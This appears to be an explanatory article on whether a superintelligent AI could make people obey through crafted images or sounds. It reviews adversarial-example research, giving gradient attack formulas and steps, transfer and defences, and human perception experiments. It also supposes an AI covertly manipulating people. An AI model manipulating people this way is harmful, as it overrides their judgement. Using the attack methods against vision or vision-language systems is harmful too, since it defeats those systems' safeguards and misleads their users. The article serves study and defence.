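# Could a superintelligence make a person obey through what they see or hear, without persuading them?

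## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Control through the senses is a hypothetical attack in which an artificial intelligence uses an image, a video or a sound to make a person do something without giving them a reason to do it. Discussions usually assume a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a person. The worry comes from attacks on machines. Researchers have shown many times that a change to a photograph too faint for a viewer to notice can make an image-recognition program give an answer the attacker chose. If the brain is also a network that has learned to recognise things, it may be vulnerable to similar inputs.

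The claim covers only cases that meet three conditions. The input must arrive through the eyes or ears, which excludes drugs, implants and magnetic stimulation of the brain. The AI must have chosen the outcome beforehand, so a picture that merely upsets people does not count. The person must also act without a reason, which excludes bribes and threats. Someone who pays because a machine threatens to publish their messages is a victim, but their judgement is working normally.

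### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version in fiction is "BLIT", a short story by the British writer David Langford, published in *Interzone* in 1988. A terrorist uses a stencil to spray a pattern called the Parrot on walls. Anyone who sees the pattern clearly dies, including four policemen who look at his stencil. He protects himself with goggles that distort his view. The image crashes the mind in roughly the way malformed data crashes a program.

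Langford's undated essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, on his website Ansible, describes how he combined two sources to form the idea. One was Gödel's theorem, which proves that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The other was his reading about the flaws of pattern-recognition software. He writes that they met "in a blaze of implausibility". Gödel's theorem now seems a poor mechanism, because it concerns what follows from a set of axioms, and people often face questions they cannot settle and do not collapse. The idea drawn from pattern recognition looks much more plausible now than it did then.

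Langford's image kills people but does not command them. The older stories in A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull*, written between 1940 and 1950, come closer to the claim. They feature "nerve lines", simple patterns that plant hypnotic commands in whoever looks at them, according to *Basilisks*, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on harmful information in fiction.

In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) gave the idea a technical basis. The paper used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained network got them wrong. One network had labelled a set of photographs correctly, but after the change it labelled every one of them "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures. This effect, known as transfer, makes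 the finding relevant to people because an attacker can inspect every connection in a network but not in a brain.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes perceptual illusions, which people craft by hand, from adversarial examples, which an algorithm generates. The algorithm needs only a score to improve, not the insight into vision that an illusionist needs, and it can keep improving that score for as long as someone pays for the computing.

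Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested such images on people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* and found that they swayed hurried viewers. They also warned that somebody might affect an election by altering a politician's photograph so that the face seems unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful series of experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

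Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who co-authored both studies, explained why the results trouble him in a short talk in December 2023, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He said that he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours and then wonders what he has just done, held there by a simple algorithm that rearranges existing posts. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text made live for his particular brain, based on his online history. He thinks he would be addicted, or outraged, or buying whichever brand of soda the system told him to buy.

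The speaker used adversarial examples as a motivating case because they let someone exert this kind of targeted control over a neural system. As evidence that people share a little of this weakness, he cited a bias of 2 to 3% in human judgements when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. That is about 52 or 53 choices in a hundred, where guessing would give 50. He also asked the audience for a show of hands, and he estimated that 50% more hands went up for the picture altered to look like a cat. That gap is much larger than the one in the experiments, and the show of hands is poor evidence for it because people could see one another vote. He concluded that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us".

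This combines two fears. The irresistible feed would consist of ordinary content that viewers understand, chosen and produced extremely well. The altered photograph influences viewers through a change they can hardly see. Sohl-Dickstein's data show a very small effect from altered photographs. They provide little evidence about the feed, which is the fear he describes most vividly.

### Persuasion, manipulation and adversarial sensory input

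Telling these fears apart requires definitions, and the fullest set comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (Seliem El-Sayed is a different researcher from the Elsayed of the image experiments). They use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that the target could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They treat coercion separately, as influence through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm.

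A narrower sense of "persuasion", also in use, is more helpful for this question. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Persuasion in this sense changes what a person believes or does through reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. A chatbot that shows a smoker the figures on lung cancer is persuading, because the smoker can look the figures up.

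Manipulation works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement, and it can use words. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that leads someone to believe they have no friends. Playing on a person's guilt or fear can work just as well as lying. Following the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of manipulation. One bypasses reason by operating outside the person's awareness, and the other counters reason by stirring up a feeling that the person notices but gives in to anyway.

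An adversarial sensory input is an image, sound or video that someone has optimized for its effect on the nervous system rather than for its meaning. The politician's photograph would be one, because a viewer who found the altered face more trustworthy would be responding to changed pixels, not to an argument or a false statement. Such inputs are clearly related to manipulation that bypasses reason. The 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, would have banned "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" alongside deceptive and manipulative ones. Unlike a lie, which has to mean something to the hearer and is still a lie in translation, an adversarial input depends on its exact physical pattern, so a description of the picture in words would not have the same effect.

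None of these borders is sharp. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body. A deepfaked voice can also fall into two categories. If a woman gets a call begging for money in her son's voice, which software has cloned from recordings, the call works because she believes her son is speaking, even though a machine shaped the sound. It stops working when she finds out that he isn't. That makes it deception, and El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresented identity and unmarked synthetic content under that heading. But if the software also adjusts the voice's loudness and pitch until more listeners comply, that part of the effect belongs with adversarial sensory input, because it might persist even after she learns the voice is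 fake, as a visual illusion does for someone who knows the trick.

A hypnotic script is also hard to classify, but under the definition above it is manipulation wherever it gets around the listener's judgement. It offers no reasons, so it is not persuasion, and the listener has to understand the words, so it is not a purely sensory attack, though a slow, rhythmic delivery may add a sensory component. Many other definitions of manipulation would exclude the script, because they require the influence to be covert and a person who sits down with a hypnotist knows what is going on.

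### From the eye or the ear to an act

Cells in the retina turn light into electrical signals, which the optic nerve carries through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex at the back of the head. Cells there respond to edges and their orientation, and areas further along respond to shapes, and then to whole objects and faces. Sound takes a similar route. The cochlea in the inner ear separates it by frequency, and the signal travels through the brainstem and the thalamus to the auditory cortex at the side of the brain. Much of the information is lost on the way. The eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, so very fine detail at the edge of a picture has no effect unless the eye moves to it. Signals also travel backwards, and the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than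 forward ones. Through these connections, expectation and context change how the earlier areas respond. The image classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues used to build their pictures had no such feedback.

After recognising something, the brain still has to value the options and select an action. Sensory areas send signals to the amygdala, which helps to mark things as threatening or rewarding, and to the orbitofrontal and ventromedial parts of the frontal lobe, where activity tracks how much a person values the available options. That value also depends on things other than the stimulus, such as hunger, memory, plans and what other people will think. On the standard account, a group of deep structures called the basal ganglia combines these signals, releases one candidate action and holds the others back, and the motor cortex then sends the command down the spinal cord. Dopamine, a chemical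 messenger that tracks whether outcomes are better or worse than expected, adjusts which actions are selected next time. Some reactions skip most of these steps, as when a sudden bang makes people flinch through a circuit in the brainstem before they can weigh any options. Such reactions are fast and hard to suppress, but they produce only a small set of fixed movements, while the claim covers any act. An attacker with a screen and a loudspeaker therefore has to influence valuation and selection through the senses, in competition with everything else that affects those stages.

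### Five grades of effect

How far along that path a stimulus must reach depends on the claimed effect. The grades below run from the weakest claim to the strongest, in a provisional order made for this question rather than taken from the literature. The first two examples are real effects and the other three are invented.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The person sees or hears something differently | Asked which of two nearly identical photographs is more like a cat, people choose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more than half the time |
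| Involuntary bodily reaction | The body responds whether the person likes it or not | Flashing light sets off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy |
| Biased choice | One option becomes somewhat more likely | An altered portrait wins a candidate a few more votes in every hundred |
| Specified act | The person does one particular thing that the AI fixed beforehand and that they would not otherwise have done | A guard watches a ten-second clip and unlocks a door |
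| Lasting obedience | The person goes on carrying out new instructions after the stimulus has ended | The guard opens doors on request for weeks |

Readers can easily mistake a result of one grade for evidence of another. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported on the first Elsayed experiment under the headline *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples*. People in the experiment saw a picture for about a sixteenth of a second and made more mistakes between, for example, cats and dogs, which is misperception. Hacking a computer usually means getting it to run the intruder's commands, and the equivalent for a person would be at least a specified act.

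A very faint signal can affect the answer to the cat question because neither photograph looks like a cat, the person has to pick one, and nothing else favours either. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The same signal may have no effect on the guard, who has orders, a job to lose and a clear view of the door. Similarly, though on a small scale, the pictures from 2018 generally did not fool viewers who could look for as long as they liked.

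Shifting a crowd's choices slightly is also different from controlling one person. If 53 people in a hundred choose the altered picture where 50 would have done so by chance, the attacker has gained about three choices and cannot tell whose. A margin that size could decide a close election, so the politician's photograph deserves some attention if the effect ever extends from pictures of cats to pictures of candidates. But an attacker who needs a particular guard to obey on a particular night could not rely on it.

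A flashing light that causes a seizure has an overwhelming effect, but the attacker cannot choose a different one, such as making the victim sign a contract. A stimulus's force, meaning how strongly it affects a person, is therefore separate from its direction, meaning how far an attacker can choose what the person does. Langford's Parrot has force but no direction. It kills the people who see it, so an attacker could not use it to make a policeman open a door.

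Low-grade results are still evidence, because the analogy between brains and image classifiers would look much weaker if the altered photographs had not affected people at all. The results make it more plausible that human perception shares some sensitivities with artificial networks, but they don't show how far any of those sensitivities extends along the path from eye to action.

Lasting obedience would require a different kind of effect from a single forced act, not just a stronger one. The person would have to understand each new instruction, plan how to carry it out and cope with surprises, so most of their mind would have to keep working as before. But whatever would normally make them refuse would have to stay disabled long after they had stopped looking at the screen. A picture that reliably provoked a single act would be an astonishing discovery, but it would not show that any picture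 could produce lasting obedience.

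## How adversarial examples control neural networks

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into a label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using weights learned in training, and produces a score for each possible label. It outputs the label with the highest score.

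During training, developers compute a loss for each example picture, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They also compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. They adjust all the weights a little to lower the loss, then move on to more pictures. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the picture, which shows which pixels to darken or lighten to get a wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that the property that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

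### The attack step by step

An attacker who wants a particular label goes through four steps:

1. Choose the output, for example "airplane" for a photograph of a dog.
2. Compute the loss for that output on the current picture, and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and trim any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.
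4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network gives the chosen label or the attacker gives up.

The perturbation budget is the most by which the altered picture may differ from the original, usually measured by the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening all 150,528 of them by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. An L-infinity budget therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while an L2 budget also allows large changes in a few places. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical L2 distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test classifiers,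 at about 130. Borji (2026) points out in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that neither norm reliably measures how different two pictures look to a person.

In the original attack, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen label, using a slow general-purpose optimizer. A much cheaper method came a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

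x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε, the most the L-infinity limit allows. The formula raises the loss for the correct label without targeting a particular wrong one. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one step made a network misread 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read such digits easily. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate on ImageNet of around 63 to 69% after one step, for any ε from 2 to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255.

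Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead of one:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₙ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget. To get a chosen label t, the attacker puts t in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

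xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₙ, t)))

Kurakin and colleagues altered each picture to try to make the network choose the label to which it had given the lowest probability. In one test on 102 ImageNet photographs, the network labelled 78.4% correctly before the attack and none afterwards. The attack took only ten steps and changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. These percentages measure how often the network was right, not how often it gave the target label.

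Crafted images can dictate what a vision-language model does next, as well as which label a network gives an image. Vision-language models take in pictures and text and write replies. Controlling one with an image is the closest machine parallel to making a person obey through what they see or hear, without persuading them.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that is a single weighted sum. Suppose it has to choose between "cat" and "dog" by multiplying each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, with a higher total favouring "dog". Every weight has size 0.01, and some are positive and others negative. The attacker may change each value by at most 1/255. If they raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, all the small contributions push the same way and the score moves by

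150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If they toss a coin for each value instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average movement is zero, and one standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

A typical random change moves the score 388 times less than the aligned change does, although both change every value by the same amount and would look equally faint. In a standard two-label classifier, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so the aligned change would take the network from 95% sure of "cat" to 95% sure of "dog". A typical random change would move its confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

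The aligned change moves the score in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the random change moves it only in proportion to the square root of that number. Knowing the weights therefore multiplies the movement by the square root of the number of values. With 100 pixel values instead of 150,528, the aligned change would move the score by only 0.004.

Szegedy and colleagues had already found a gap of this kind in real networks. They added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero. Good results on ordinary or random inputs are therefore weak evidence about what a search might find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an extreme case, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres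 in a space of many dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, but its learned boundary was wrong in most directions, so there had to be points it would misclassify.

Near-linearity can explain only part of why deep networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the weighted sum, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing the regions of input space within which a network is exactly linear. Original pictures and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Thousands of invisible changes can still add up to a large effect, but a real network's response can depart from linearity even over a very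 short distance. The iterated attack accounts for this by computing a new gradient after every step.

### Other networks and other pictures

An attacker who cannot inspect the target network can build the input on a surrogate network they can inspect, and rely on transfer, meaning that the input also works on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by the tendency of networks trained for the same task to learn similar functions. Their gradients then point partly in the same direction, and a perturbation only has to align partly with the target's gradient to raise the target's loss. They tested this explanation by building adversarial examples against a deep network and testing a simple linear classifier on them. When both models got a picture wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

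A method that controls one network perfectly can have no effect on another. In an early study, Szegedy and colleagues tested altered digits on networks other than the one they had built them for. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, with the highest between two almost identical simple classifiers. Borji studied an inverted attack, in which a large change makes a picture unrecognisable to people while the network keeps its original answer. A second network also kept that answer about 97% of the time on handwritten digits, but only about 10% of the time on ImageNet photographs, and never at the largest changes.

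Some perturbations also work on pictures that the attacker has never seen. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced nearly invisible patterns, each of which makes a network mislabel most natural images it is added to. To make one, the attacker goes through a set of training pictures, pushes each out of the region where the network labels it correctly, and adds up the pushes, shrinking the total to stay within a size limit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that only 2,000 training pictures are needed to make a pattern that fools ImageNet networks about half the time, and that such patterns often transfer between networks. The attacker doesn't have to compute a new change for every picture, but the method doesn't control which wrong label the network gives.

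### Features, not bugs

Similar networks may share weaknesses because those weaknesses come from the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain many patterns that predict the right label well, but that people do not notice these patterns and a tiny change can reverse them. The paper calls them non-robust features. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses these patterns as well as the shapes that people rely on. An attacker can then change the patterns without changing the shapes.

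Their main experiment can be illustrated with photographs of birds and bicycles. A researcher alters photographs of birds until a network labels them "bicycle", files them under that label, and does the reverse with photographs of bicycles. A person would say that every label in the new collection is wrong. The researcher then trains a fresh network on this collection alone. Surprisingly, the fresh network does well at identifying birds and bicycles in ordinary photographs. It could have learned this only if the alterations contained patterns that really do go with bicycles or birds.

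Later papers accept only part of this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless texture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to other adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features at all and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

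The disagreement affects whether an attack on one network could also work on other systems. Any system that learns from the same pictures, possibly including a person's visual system, might pick up a predictive pattern in them, but a blind spot in one network's weights gives no reason to expect an effect on any other. The experiment with birds and bicycles is strong evidence that shared patterns exist, but it does not show what proportion of adversarial examples depend on them.

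### How robust networks are now

The main defence is to train on the attack. In adversarial training, developers alter each training picture to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and then adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as

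min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes δ and E is the average over training examples. The attacker's problem is inside the brackets and the developer's is outside. To solve the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, which is essentially the iterated attack started from a random point within the budget. The defence needs a large network, because the boundaries between labels become more complicated. When they trained very small networks this way, the networks gave the same answer to every picture.

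Adversarial training also changes what an attack looks like. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes attacks on the adversarially trained digit-reading network of Mądry and colleagues. When the L2 limit on changes to the image was large enough for an attack to succeed, the attacker had to alter the digit in ways people notice, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on it labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6% correctly without an attack and 75.28% under an attack with the same limit. The two results are not strictly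 comparable because the attacks differed. Networks have clearly improved a great deal, but even the most robust one mislabelled about a quarter of the pictures under attack.

Robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four high-performing robust networks. The best one's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3% when an attack could change each colour value in a pixel by at most 4 on a 255-point scale. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet networks were also less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design, by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

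This kind of training also doesn't protect against changes outside the limits used in training. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two robust networks to confident but conflicting answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They also tested the pictures on 17 other robust networks that hadn't been used to make them. These networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore still match human judgments imperfectly, even when choosing between only two labels.

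### What the attacker relied on

The attacks in this literature generally had four advantages, and whether anyone could obtain them against a person is a separate question.

- The attacker had the target's gradients or a good surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with seven-step perturbations from three sources. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% when they used its own gradients, and to 64.2% when they used those of a separately trained copy. With gradients from the same design trained in the ordinary way it stayed at 86.0%, so the poorly matched surrogate was almost useless.

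- The attacker could make many trials. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on a single picture. Reznik and colleagues managed without gradients, but each of their searches could try up to 11,000 candidate pictures, and they ran 2,688 searches to make most of their collection. They also needed the exact probabilities that the networks gave to each label, because a bare answer would have told them much less about which candidates were improving.

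- The target did not change between the search and the attack. A network with fixed weights does not tire or learn from the pictures an attacker tries on it. When developers do retrain it, old attacks can lose most of their force. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on one-step adversarial examples, examples built against the original version caused errors only 19.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for that kind of network without such training. They had trained it against exactly this kind of attack, so an unrelated change in the weights might have done less.

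- The attacker controlled the exact input. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the results to the network. In the test where the digital files had reduced accuracy to zero, the network got 69.6% of the photographed versions right, close to the 76.5% it managed on photographed prints of the originals. Cruder one-step changes with a budget of 16 survived much better. An attacker who can predict the distortion has another option. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), perturbations calculated with the printer and camera taken into account often brought accuracy on the photographed prints to zero, though the same perturbations worked poorly on the original digital files.

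## Optimized images that change what people see

Researchers can't compute how a person's answer would change with each pixel of a photograph, so they use neural networks as surrogates when designing adversarial images to test on people. They optimize a picture to change the answers of one or more networks, show it to volunteers, and count how often the volunteers' answers shift in the same direction. The effects range from a bias of two choices in a hundred to most people placing a picture in a category the experimenters had picked beforehand. The size depends on which networks were used, how much the picture was allowed to change, and what the volunteers had to decide.

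### Pictures flashed for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each, or 71 in some sessions. Ten frames of high-contrast noise followed each photograph to cut short further visual processing. The person then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. The researchers designed each alteration to fool ten neural networks at once, and gave each network a filter that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. They limited the change in any colour value to 32 of the 255 levels, which is enough to notice on a screen.

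To test whether people made more mistakes simply because the altered pictures were worse, the researchers also flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. The 38 people took part in up to three sessions each, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the upright alteration than with the flipped one. In a later analysis of the same experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues put the average difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

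Another condition tested whether the alteration could steer people towards a particular wrong answer. For example, people saw an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and had to call it a cat or a dog. Both answers were wrong, so lost detail could not favour either one. In all three groups, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time. The researchers detected this bias in quick answers but did not detect it in the slowest third.

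Some of the extra errors in the main condition may still come from damage to the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit, and people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. They accept that an alteration this large may have covered up parts of the animal people needed to see. That doesn't explain the aeroplane results, so those are better evidence that something in the alteration pointed towards "dog".

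### Two near-identical pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time pressure and made the alterations much smaller. Volunteers looked at two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named thing. Both versions showed the same original object, so it could not guide the choice. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Three experiments used this layout, with 389, 396 and 389 people, and each person made 96 judgements that counted.

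The first experiment compared two versions of a cat photograph, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other altered to look less like one. People preferred the first by 3 to 5 percentage points over chance, but they may just have liked the sharper picture. The second experiment compared a photograph altered towards some other category with the same photograph carrying the mirror image of that alteration. The bias was 5 to 7 points. People could have picked whichever version looked more distorted, although a separate check suggested that they did not.

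The third experiment is the most convincing. Both versions of the picture had a real alteration, for example one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A preference for sharp or distorted pictures would favour the same version for both questions, but people's choices changed with the question, again by 5 to 7 points on average. At the smallest limit on the alteration, 2 levels, people chose the intended version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to build the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

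Measuring these biases took some 37,000 judgements, and the alterations didn't change what the pictures appeared to show. When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. When asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, they could lean slightly towards the one the networks rated as more cat-like without doubting that both were omelettes.

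### From a dog to a prescribed animal

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects. The researchers recruited 119 people online and showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot, with no visual noise afterwards. The person then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. At least two people judged each picture in the analysis. The researchers used plain circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

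They built the pictures with four versions of ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. One had ordinary training. The other three were adversarially trained, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers call these networks guide models, because each one steers the search through possible pictures. They ran two kinds of attack:

- In the first, the search only had to push the picture out of its original category. With the guide trained at a budget of 3, and an L2 budget of 30 for the picture, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal.
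- In the second, the search had to reach a particular one of the other eight categories. At the same budget, people named the prescribed animal about 60% of the time, where blind guessing would give 11%.

Pictures built with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people in either case.

The starting photograph did not matter much. People chose the prescribed category in 51% of answers when the researchers started from fresh photographs of the same animals from another source, and in 55% when they started from miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from random noise raised this to 70%, though for some categories the results did not look convincing. The researchers also targeted nine new animal categories that the network had no labels for. They altered the picture to bring the network's internal response closer to its average response to 60 photographs of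 each animal. This also worked, but somewhat less well.

Gaziv and colleagues suggest that short routes between categories, which they call "wormholes", start from almost any picture. The 90% figure supports this for routes out of a picture's original category, but the 60% figure is weaker evidence for routes into any chosen category. They also say that routes to every category may not always be nearby.

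### How large the changes were

A budget of 30 sounds small beside the typical distance of 130 between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, or the greatest possible distance of 388. But it covers 150,528 colour values, each running from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly, every value would move by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

of the full range, or about 20 of the 255 levels. This is a root-mean-square average, so some parts of a picture can change far more than this and others hardly at all.

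The table puts the experiments on a common scale. For the first three rows, the average is an upper limit because a search may change some values by less than the budget allows. The L2 column assumes the picture size that Gaziv and colleagues used.

| Experiment | Limit on the change | Average change, in levels out of 255 | As an L2 norm | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | 2 levels per value | up to 2 | up to 3 | Chose the intended picture of two 52% of the time |
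| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | 16 levels per value | up to 16 | up to 24 | Made few errors when naming a single picture |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 levels per value | up to 32 | up to 49 | Made more errors after a brief flash |
| Gaziv and colleagues, threshold | L2 norm of 9 | 6 | 9 | Began to name the prescribed animal more than 10% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main test | L2 norm of 30 | 20 | 30 | Named the prescribed animal about 60% of the time |

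The budget in the main test by Gaziv and colleagues is therefore about ten times the smallest one that Veerabadran and colleagues used, so the 60% does not measure the effect of an imperceptible change. But size alone does not explain the results. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes as large or larger, and people with time to look were generally not fooled. Gaziv and colleagues also estimated that people's answers are stable under random noise up to an L2 norm of about 30.

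It is also hard to tell from these numbers whether a viewer would notice the changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a small test of this with pictures built to fool vision-language models. People who knew that some of the pictures had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16 levels, and 27.4% at 8 levels. In a second test, ten people had to pick the 20 most altered pictures out of 40, again at a limit of 16 levels. They caught 84% of those made by one rival method and about 30% of those made by the paper's new method.

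### Why adversarially trained guides succeeded

The search can raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" through small changes to non-robust features, without making the image look more like a cat. An adversarially trained network responds much less to those features, so the search has to make larger, coordinated changes, which a person would more often count as evidence of a cat too.

The results fit this account, although Gaziv and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. The guide trained at a budget of 1 had less effect on people than the one trained at 3. The guide trained at 10 also worked, but the image changes had to reach an L2 norm of 11, rather than 9 with the guide trained at 3, before more than 10% of answers named the prescribed animal. With the ordinary guide, answers never reached that level at any norm up to 30. An intermediate amount of adversarial training therefore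 seems to work best for this purpose.

The earlier experiments had no adversarially trained guides, but they partly made up for this by designing each change to fool several networks at once, so that it could not depend on the quirks of one. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks. When they altered a picture of a cat towards "dog", the result looked less and less like a dog as they removed networks from the set. Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks and also made each alteration survive random rotation, scaling and shifting.

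The type of network also mattered. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small local filters, while self-attention networks can compare distant parts of it directly. When people had to choose between pictures altered using the two types, they chose those from the self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those networks' alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's choices were weakly correlated with how much edge structure an alteration contained.

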